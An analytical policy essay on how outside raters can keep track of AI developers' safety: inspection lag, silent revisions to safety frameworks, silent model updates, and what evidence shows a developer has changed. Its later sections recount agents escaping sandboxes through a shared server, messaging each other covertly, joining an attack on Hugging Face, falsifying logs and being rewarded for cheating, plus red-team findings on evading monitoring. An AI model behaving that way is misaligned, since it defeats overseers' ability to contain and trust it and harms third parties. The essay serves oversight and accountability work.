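A scheme that depends on re-inspection works badly if the inspectors don't return. From 2012 to 2020, the law exempted most English schools rated "outstanding" from routine inspection. In 2021–22, Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, fully inspected 370 of the formerly exempt schools, which had gone an average of about 13 years without an inspection. It reported that 83% lost the top rating. Most of these became "good", but 21% of the 370 dropped further, to "requires improvement" or "inadequate".

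This doesn't mean that 83% of all outstanding ratings had been wrong, because Ofsted gave priority to schools that had waited longest. A school could also lose its rating without having got worse, because Ofsted had introduced a new inspection framework in 2019. But parents who relied on the old ratings couldn't tell which schools would keep them. The exemption also gave schools much less reason to worry about the next inspection.

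The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which rates hospitals, care homes and other services in England, fell behind even though it had exempted no one from inspection. Penny Dash's 2024 review of the regulator estimated that about one in five of the locations it could inspect had never received a rating. Ratings were 3.9 years old on average, and the oldest for a National Health Service hospital was about ten years old. The CQC carried out almost 16,000 inspections in 2019–20 but only about 7,000 in 2023–24.

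Dash also criticised the CQC for combining the results of inspections several years apart into a current rating. The date on such a rating is that of its newest part, so the public could mistake old evidence for new. A service that had improved also had no reliable way to get a better rating.

### What would suit AI developers

The trucking scheme would not transfer well to AI. FMCSA can compare each company with many others, but the largest edition of the AI Safety Index covers nine developers, so moving up one place would change a developer's percentile by about 12 points. Few developers have had enough serious incidents for a meaningful rate. The scheme's 24-month look-back period would cover several generations of a developer's models, including many that nobody uses any more.

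Larkfield's cutback in code review became public in May 2026, and the company had reversed it by the end of that year. Under FMCSA's time weights, the episode would still count at two thirds of its original weight in March 2027 and later at one third, until May 2028, whether or not Larkfield had restored any of the review. Under the NRC's rule, an inspector who checked the repair in January 2027 could have closed the finding that month, but without a repair it would have stayed open.

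For serious failures, then, a rater of AI developers should follow the NRC. It should keep the finding open until an outsider has checked the repair, then mark it closed but leave it visible. It should also keep such findings out of any average, so that good grades for transparency can't offset an unrepaired security failure. If the failure was especially serious, the rater could keep checking the developer more often for a year or two after closing the finding.

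Minor faults are common enough to measure as a rate. A rating should probably use the number of faults per check over about the past year, counting checks that found nothing and giving more weight to the latest six months. Developers should lose little or nothing for faults they find, report and promptly fix themselves, or they will have a reason to stop looking.

Test results apply to a particular model, so a rater should stop using them as evidence of current safety once the developer replaces that model. Evidence about who can stop a release may stay useful longer, since Brundage and colleagues expect governance to change more slowly than models. A single look-back period would therefore be too long for test results or too short for evidence about governance.

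Every grade also needs an expiry date. If the rater hasn't gathered new evidence by then, it should replace the grade with "not recently assessed". Ofsted and the CQC in effect repeated the old grade instead. A developer that says it has fixed a serious fault should get an inspection within a fixed time, perhaps three months. If the inspectors can't come by then, the rater should mark the finding "repair claimed, not checked". The developer would then get no credit for an unchecked claim, and readers would know that the delay was the inspectors' fault.

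The biggest obstacle is access. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants and can order a plant to shut down, but the Future of Life Institute has no such powers. A rater without those powers can date its evidence, separate serious findings from minor ones and let old grades expire, but it can't confirm that a company has fixed a problem if the company won't let anyone in to check.

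## Can outsiders see when an AI developer changes its rules or its models?

Outsiders can usually tell that a developer has published a new version of its safety framework, but the developer's account of the revision seldom lists every change. Changes to models are harder to follow, because a developer can alter a model already in use without changing its name. Both problems add to assessment lag, because graders can't account for changes they don't know about.

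### Comparing revisions with developers' accounts of them

Suppose Larkfield's framework promises that a human engineer will review every change to the code that trains its models. The next version promises a review only when a manager considers the change risky. If Larkfield's changelog states this, a reader learns that the promise has become weaker. If the changelog mentions only "an updated approach to code review", she knows to check that part of the framework, but not that the promise is weaker. If it doesn't mention code review, she has no reason to check. Zhu calls the change *announced* in the first case, *partially announced* in the second and *silent* in the third.

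Zhu collected the public versions of frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one after the 2024 Seoul summit. Seven of these developers had at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven and tracked 710 instances of commitments across the pairs, including commitments that appeared only in the newer version.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. New wording with the same force didn't count. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The account could be a changelog, an announcement or a redline, but not an employee's personal comments.

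The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It has two forms, because a partially announced change could reasonably count either way:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, it made 86 material changes. In its account of the changes, Anthropic announced 28, partially announced 31 and left out 27. The rate of unannounced changes is 67% (58 of 86) under the strict count, which includes partially announced changes, and 31% (27 of 86) under the lenient count, which excludes them.

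Anthropic's account ran to more than 14,000 words and explained why the company had loosened its promises to act alone, including the pledge to pause. But according to Zhu, it didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that the company had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
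|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
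| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The totals leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Those revisions contained 88 material changes. If all of them counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%, so leaving xAI out makes the industry look more transparent.

Some of the partially announced changes are easy to misread. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level in terms of AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. The new version refers only to "historical rates", which is harder to test, but the company described its definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement. Microsoft changed how often it discusses improvements to its framework from every six months to every twelve, which it described in its changelog as "adjusting the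 update cadence".

Developers sometimes announce unwelcome changes plainly. Meta stated in its changelog that it had changed the consequence of a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't comply with its own safety procedures. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk until it could comply, and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision. A narrower promise to pause training remained until February 2026. The retreat from these commitments is already familiar from press coverage, but dating all of it to February 2026 puts part of it 16 months too late.

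### Which way the commitments moved

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Zhu's count of 230 includes 54 changes that made a commitment weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Excluding those changes from both totals only lowers the share to 70%.

However, the 75% doesn't include the 173 commitments that developers added. With these included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. The figures also give the same weight to a pledge to pause as to a pledge to hold a meeting. They are good evidence that developers have tended to loosen their existing promises, but they don't show that frameworks became weaker overall.

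Developers described weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%), and weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. So developers were about as likely to leave out a strengthening as a weakening, but when they mentioned a weakening, they were more likely to be vague about it.

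Google DeepMind's version 3.1 has the lowest strict rate in the table, and that average hides a large difference between strengthenings and weakenings. The company's changelog clearly identified eight of ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings, so a reader who relied on it would have had very little idea that anything had become weaker.

This doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide the weakenings. Zhu considers two explanations. One is that the people who write a changelog in a large organisation may not know about every edit, but that wouldn't explain why they describe weakenings less clearly. The other is decoupling, which would explain it, since an organisation that adopts policies partly for show has reason to advertise what it adds. But the writers may also just be keen on the new parts of the framework, which they may have spent months working on.

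### How far to trust the numbers

Language models did much of the coding. Claude, made by Anthropic, assisted with the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest. Three further Claude runs differed from the existing coding on at least one code in 249 rows, so Zhu reviewed those rows again. No other person coded the data independently, and Zhu, who settled the disagreements, acknowledges having also designed the codebook and held the hypothesis.

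The lenient rate depended heavily on these decisions. It fell from 53% to 30% after the disputed rows were re-examined, mostly because changes were reclassified from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and which way they went. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the changes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

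I therefore think "about two thirds" is a reasonable estimate of the share of changes that a reader couldn't clearly identify, but the 30% is much less certain. Both rates fell when Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate was then 49% and the lenient rate 20%. There is also no comparison with other industries, so a bank's or an airline's revisions might score no better.

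### Announcements, changelogs and redlines

An announcement usually explains a company's reasons for a change, which a reader can't get from the new text alone. A changelog is better for finding particular changes, but it includes only those its writer chose to list. A redline shows every change to the text, including changes in punctuation.

| Form of account | What a reader learns | What she still has to work out | Strict rate |
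|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative announcement | The main themes and the reasons for them | Which commitments changed | 70% |
| Itemised changelog | The changes that the developer chose to list | What it left out, and the direction of vague items | 61% |
| Redline | Every edit to the text | Which edits matter, and in which direction they go | 0% by definition |

The gap between announcements and changelogs could easily be due to chance, since it rests on three revisions of one kind and five of the other. Zhu also found that accounts listing more items tended to leave less unidentified, while the length of an account made little difference. But the pattern nearly disappears when the number of items is measured relative to the number of changes they had to cover. Eight revisions are too few to establish how much listing more items helps.

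The zero for redlines is true by construction, so Zhu tested one in detail. Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 had five material changes. The redline marked all five, including two that the changelog and version history published with it left unclear on the strict reading. But it didn't state the direction of those two, and six of its 15 blocks of edits were editorial. A reader could get through 15 blocks in a few minutes, but a redline of a completely rewritten framework would be little more than the whole old text struck out and the whole new text inserted.

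Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the largest, from 2.2 to 3.0.

None of these accounts helps if a company replaces a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Nearly all the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but Meta's March 2025 replacement materially changed two commitments. One edit narrowed the framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. Both files were labelled version 1.1, so a citation to that version could refer to either set of rules.

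Outsiders can measure some lags more precisely when versions are dated. The safety index didn't give a date for Meta's revised framework, so the delay before the July 2026 grades could have been from 34 to 240 days. Zhu dates the revised version to 7 April 2026, which makes the delay 91 days.

### When the model changes but its name doesn't

Outsiders can at least read a framework, which is a public document, but a deployed model is a service running on computers they don't control. The service's behaviour depends on more than the trained model. The developer can edit the system prompt, adjust the filters that block dangerous requests, or send some users' questions to a smaller model. Any of these changes could make the service safer or less safe without changing the name that users see.

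*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change a *silent update* unless the provider discloses it and links it to a named version and a date. The paper's Silent Updates Scorecard uses 29 questions to grade nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The questions cover matters such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, and whether an outsider can link a safety evaluation to the model on sale. The paper also grades seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock, which run models from several developers.

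Scores ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI out of a possible 37, with an average of 16.4. The individual answers are more useful than the totals:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents how to select a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
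| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version that it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders match the model on sale to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish serious safety tests, but an outsider can't confirm that the tests apply to the model she is using. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while customers can select a dated version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that connects the tested models to the dated versions.

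Anthropic came closest to connecting its test results to the model it released. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released version. However, some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but it means that not every number in the card describes the released model. Even where the card names the version, customers have to take the company's word that this is the version answering them.

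A developer can also keep a model's name while changing the model it refers to. DeepSeek's customers could request "deepseek-chat" for 19 months, during which the company moved the name through ten documented releases. DeepSeek recorded these changes in its release notes, but if a researcher had tested "deepseek-chat" in the first month and given no date, her readers would have had to guess which model she tested.

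People who use a chatbot know even less than customers who connect to the model directly. None of the seven companies that offer both a chatbot and direct access disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running. The same model can also behave differently on another company's servers. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. A retired model may still be on sale elsewhere. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it for another 143 days.

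All this makes it harder for raters to follow the rule that they should stop using test results once a developer replaces the model that was tested. If the new model has the same name, a rater may not find out about the change, and may go on crediting the developer for a safeguard it has switched off or criticising it for a weakness it has repaired.

Outsiders could notice changes by testing a service repeatedly, but six of the nine companies have terms restricting benchmarking or competitive use that could discourage this. Only Cohere, which had one of the highest scores, bans benchmarking outright. The other five use broader wording about competing products, so academics might well be safe in practice, but they would need legal advice to be sure.

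The scorecard measures whether outsiders could detect and trace a silent update, not how many there have been, so a company that scored zero might never have made one. One rater assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them. Meta's low score may partly reflect restricted access to its service during the study.

Better identification does seem technically possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a *content hash*, a code calculated from its files that changes if they do. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records the code can later confirm that she is using the same version. She would still have to trust the host to run the files that match the code, and a developer whose service combines several models, filters and prompts would need such codes to cover all of them.

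### What the law requires

California and the European Union both regulate revisions to developers' safety frameworks, but neither clearly requires a developer to list each change. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

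The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". A company's framework has to describe what would prompt an update to the framework and how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so companies have a good deal of say in both.

In Europe, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every update to a framework to come with a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why" it changed. The code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves.

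| Duty | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it |
| Explain a revision | A justification for any material modification | A changelog explaining how and why, with a version number and date |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company approves the update |
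| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Report on a changed model | Before or at release of a substantially modified version | When a change materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable, and otherwise at least every six months for the most capable models |

The six-month rule has exceptions, for example when the model hasn't changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month. If a deliberate change to a model makes the new report necessary, the company has to finish the report before releasing the change. It must then give the AI Office access to the report within five business days of approving it, though the Office can allow up to 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.

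The code goes further than California's law on changes to deployed models. It lists new tools, extra computing power and new uses among the possible reasons to update a report, so a company may have to update one even if it hasn't retrained the model. But these reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. European officials could therefore have current information about a model while journalists and independent graders still rely on the old system card.

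California's law relies more on the public, but it allows redactions for trade secrets and security. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an amendment cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is not much for a company with revenue in the billions.

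It is too early to tell whether these duties have made revisions clearer. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Both groups are small, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, so the comparison is weak evidence of the law's effect.

### Should developers have to list every change?

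Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. For Larkfield, an entry might read: "Section 4.2, human review of training code. Before: every change. Now: changes that a manager considers risky. Weaker." A justification would explain why the company made the change, but readers first need the entry to know what changed.

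Documenting the changes would take little work. The eight revisions in the table had an average of 49 material changes each. Even if each entry took 20 minutes to write, one person could have documented Anthropic's 86 changes in less than four working days. Software can produce a redline of the old and new versions in seconds.

Legal risk could be a greater burden. If Larkfield labelled a change "stronger" and a court later decided it was weaker, the company might have made a misleading statement about how it manages risk. Its lawyers would want to examine every entry. Some changes are also hard to label, since nearly a fifth of the changes to existing commitments strengthened them in some ways and weakened them in others. A law could avoid much of this burden by letting companies write "mixed" and print the old and new wording side by side.

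A listing duty might also discourage specific promises, because a framework with 100 precise commitments produces more entries, and more embarrassing headlines, than one with ten vague ones. Stelling and colleagues already found many commitments too vague to check, and this would make that problem worse.

Companies could also comply while obscuring important changes. They could call every weakening a "clarification", list an important change among 80 small ones, or move a commitment to another document and describe the move as reorganisation. Zhu recognises that a company could publish a redline marking every edit without showing which edits matter. Regulators could reduce these risks by requiring each entry to show the old and new text, including text in companion documents, and by checking a sample of entries themselves.

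Anyone can compare two versions of a public document, and a language model can do much of the work, but only while both versions are still available. Zhu couldn't retrieve three known documents and had to get 14 others from the Internet Archive. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

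I would therefore start with the duties that require the least effort and are hardest to evade: keeping every version online, giving every edited file a new number and date, and publishing a redline. A list of material changes and their direction would help readers more, but it depends on the company's judgement, so someone would need to check it. The EU's AI Office may not need a new law to ask for such a list, because it could interpret "how" in the code's changelog rule to cover each commitment that changed. It already receives the documents it would need to check the list.

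Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of change to a deployed model should each trigger a different response. A large change in capabilities or in what the model refuses would require a full new evaluation. A smaller measured drift in behaviour would require the developer to update its documentation. For a change to a component, such as a filter or system prompt, the developer would add an entry to a public log within a fixed time. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest.

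The thresholds are only illustrations, and a company could keep its model's answers to the official test questions stable while the model's other behaviour changed. The log would also be more burdensome than a list of framework changes, because a company might adjust its filters every day, and detailed entries could help attackers get round them. A brief public entry with the date and the type of component, and a fuller one for the regulator, would avoid most of these problems. A grader could see from the public entry that the system card describes an earlier version of the service, though not whether the new filter works.

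## What evidence would show that a developer's conduct has changed?

The best evidence that a developer has changed is evidence it could hardly have produced without changing. A company's own statement is usually the weakest evidence, and the strongest is the findings of outsiders who work inside the company and are free to publish what they find. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI promised a long list of repairs. It has since published much evidence that it is making them, but nearly all of that evidence was produced by OpenAI itself.

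### Six kinds of evidence

Suppose Larkfield still reviews only a sample of its AI-written code but wants outsiders to believe that it reviews every change. It could write a false statement in an afternoon and a false policy in a few weeks. If outsiders checked every month how many changes lacked a reviewer's signature, Larkfield would have to keep forging signatures. To publish an incident report with verified remedies, it would have to persuade someone outside the company to confirm a repair it hadn't made. If an auditor chose her own sample of changes, Larkfield would need a convincing fake review for any change she might pick. And if evaluators worked in its offices for a year, every engineer they talked to would have to keep the secret.

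| Evidence, from easiest to hardest to fake | What it shows | When it goes out of date | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | What the company is willing to claim | At the next unannounced change | The company |
| New policy | What staff are supposed to do | When the company revises it or stops following it | The company, though anyone can read a published policy |
| Repeated tests on a fixed method | Whether one measured behaviour has changed | When the model changes, or the developer learns to prepare for the test | Anyone for a public product, the company for internal models |
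| Incident report with verified remedies | Whether the company repaired a known fault | When the repaired system changes | Usually the company |
| Outside audit | Whether practice matched the company's claims during the audit | Within weeks for models, more slowly for governance | The company, unless a law requires the audit |
| Evaluators inside the company | How staff behave from day to day | Soon after the evaluators leave or lose access | The company |

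This ranking of evidence is a rule of thumb. An auditor who reads only documents learns little more than someone who reads the policy, and an incident report that nobody has checked is no stronger evidence than any other company statement.

Some statements are also better evidence than others. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from the companies' conduct, and called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual practice. But a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing admission, so OpenAI's statement that its staff missed warning signs is better evidence than its statement that it has fixed the problem.

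Repeated tests show change only if the tester keeps the method fixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could be the first test in such a series. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk from the companies' internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May. By then, agents at OpenAI had been leaving one another messages on an internal server for a week. The report couldn't cover this, even though its evidence was only about nine weeks old.

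Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before its release would not have helped either, because the behaviour behind the breach arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the conclusion is still reasonable, since the model that led the attack was never intended for release.

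### A repair that lasted 47 hours

OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The set included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal server called Artifactory. Some agents that got stuck discovered they could use this server to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

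They had done the same during training in May and June. On 4 July their activity crashed the server. OpenAI's security team blocked one route that agents had used to gain administrator powers, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the new server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day, so anyone who checked the repair then would have thought it had worked. An agent reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

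The security team had closed a route without understanding what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another team had noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a day after a security alert. It announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026).

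### What OpenAI promised and who has checked

The register below covers the main remedies that OpenAI promised in August, as they stood in late November 2026.

| Failure | Promised remedy | Evidence that OpenAI carried it out | Who checked | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared server (26 May, and again on 8 July) | Stricter isolation of research computers (18 and 26 August) | OpenAI's account of its new offline environments and its attempts to break out of them (23 October) | OpenAI | Whether outsiders could still find a way out |
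| Monitoring software didn't cover the tests (July) | Monitoring of all training and tests in which the stronger models use tools (18 August) | OpenAI says the rule is in force and that it has patched flaws found by outsiders (22 October) | METR and Redwood Research, but only the system as of 21 July | The patches and the coverage of the new system |
| Training rewarded cheating and unauthorised messages (May and June) | New training and grading (26 August) | OpenAI says it is building some of this into its next models | OpenAI | Whether the new models behave differently |
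| Early warnings did not lead to an adequate response (late May to July) | Clearer rules for escalation and round-the-clock alerts (26 August) | OpenAI says it contained a new incident in September | OpenAI | How quickly staff noticed and responded |

Under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI's technical report lists both controls in force and tools that the company "is developing", such as one that would let staff quickly halt tests company-wide. A reader who skimmed the headings would think all of these changes were complete.

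OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new requirement to monitor models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement-learning training (training by reward) or in tests. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, or they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and a significant number of research tasks were still on hold on 18 August. These burdens are some evidence that the reform is real, because a company that wanted only to look careful would prefer something less demanding, though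 outsiders haven't confirmed the 20% figure.

OpenAI's effectiveness figures are harder to interpret. It reports that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. This supports its view that missing safeguards contributed to the breach, but it doesn't show whether the new training works. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, it had used what it learned from the breach to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, a good result on the same incident is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

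### What the outside investigators looked at

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the breach. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

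Their investigation is good evidence about the failure but not about the repairs, because OpenAI's planned remedies were outside its scope. They also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. Newspaper readers could easily miss this, since the two reports came out on the same day and Fortune (2026) covered them together. The Decoder reported that METR later said a full investigation should cover whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an answer to that question for this breach.

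The two reports also leave it unclear whether agents falsified any of the logs that OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI says it observed agents trying to falsify their records, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, by making it look as though they had run a different command. The two statements may concern different runs or different logs. But a monitor that reads a falsified record could miss what an agent did, so the next outside check should resolve this question.

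METR and Redwood came closer to checking a remedy in a separate exercise. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tried to find ways around OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They had access to the company's code, the monitors' instructions and about a dozen of its researchers and engineers, according to Rein and Kaufman (2026), *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They found a way for agents to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also estimated that only 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

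This exercise started on the day OpenAI announced its role in the breach, and it covered the monitoring system as it stood then. Rein and Kaufman published their summary 93 days later, on 22 October. Their findings don't prove that the August remedies worked or failed. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

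Repeating the exercise would be the easiest way to fill much of the gap. If the same researchers used the same method on the new system and estimated its coverage at 99%, outsiders would have a measurement, with a date, that showed an improvement.

### The September incident

Less than four weeks after OpenAI published its technical report, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had said that technical controls kept high-risk work off the internet, even by indirect routes. Either those controls did not yet cover this model, or a configuration error was enough to defeat them. OpenAI says it contained the incident, which would count in favour of its detection and response, but only OpenAI has described how they performed.

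OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, which implies that the pause began around 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts the decision on 25 September. The company may have stopped some work first and extended the pause later.

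During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It described the work three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

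A sceptic can point out that the isolation OpenAI described in August failed within weeks, both by accident and under attack. OpenAI had also claimed only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves room for difficult routes. A more favourable observer can reply that a company with sham remedies would be unlikely to attack its own defences and publish the results. On balance, OpenAI seems to be really trying, but it does not seem to have succeeded by August. Neither argument establishes much about how strong the defences are now.

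Only incidents that began after a remedy was in place can show whether it failed, so the other incidents that came to light in the autumn are weaker evidence about the remedies than they seem. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, for example by posting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But the government incidents happened during the summer, and OpenAI had been searching its old records since the breach, so the list may have grown because it was looking harder.

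### How far the pledges of embedded evaluators have got

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. By late November, Anthropic had largely kept the promise for one evaluator, while OpenAI had made a more limited start.

On 15 October, 33 days after the pledges, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and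 needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, 65 days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access. The assessors include METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements provide less access than Altman promised. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord that it and other companies signed at the White House in late September. Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, but hopes that this first phase will lead to the promised access.

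Anthropic's pledge built on earlier outside work on its Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. The report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, makes claims about the size of the sabotage risk, the risk that a model might secretly work against its developer. It also describes many of the internal monitoring and security systems that are supposed to contain that risk. The report was detailed enough for outsiders to test, and David Rein, who later took part in the OpenAI exercise, spent three weeks attacking some of these systems for METR. According to METR (2026), the flaws he found did not severely undermine the report's major claims, and Anthropic had patched some of the flaws by the time METR published its account.

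Rein's exercise also produced records of covert attacks by agents and a small set of test questions about attack strategies. Anthropic could test its future monitors against the same attacks, so the inspection would become a repeated test. The Risk Reports still leave out a good deal, which Anthropic attributes to some material relevant to its safety work being useful to malicious actors or commercially sensitive, such as details of its training and computing power. It offers the embedded evaluators as a way to address this, since they can see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

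### What current law adds

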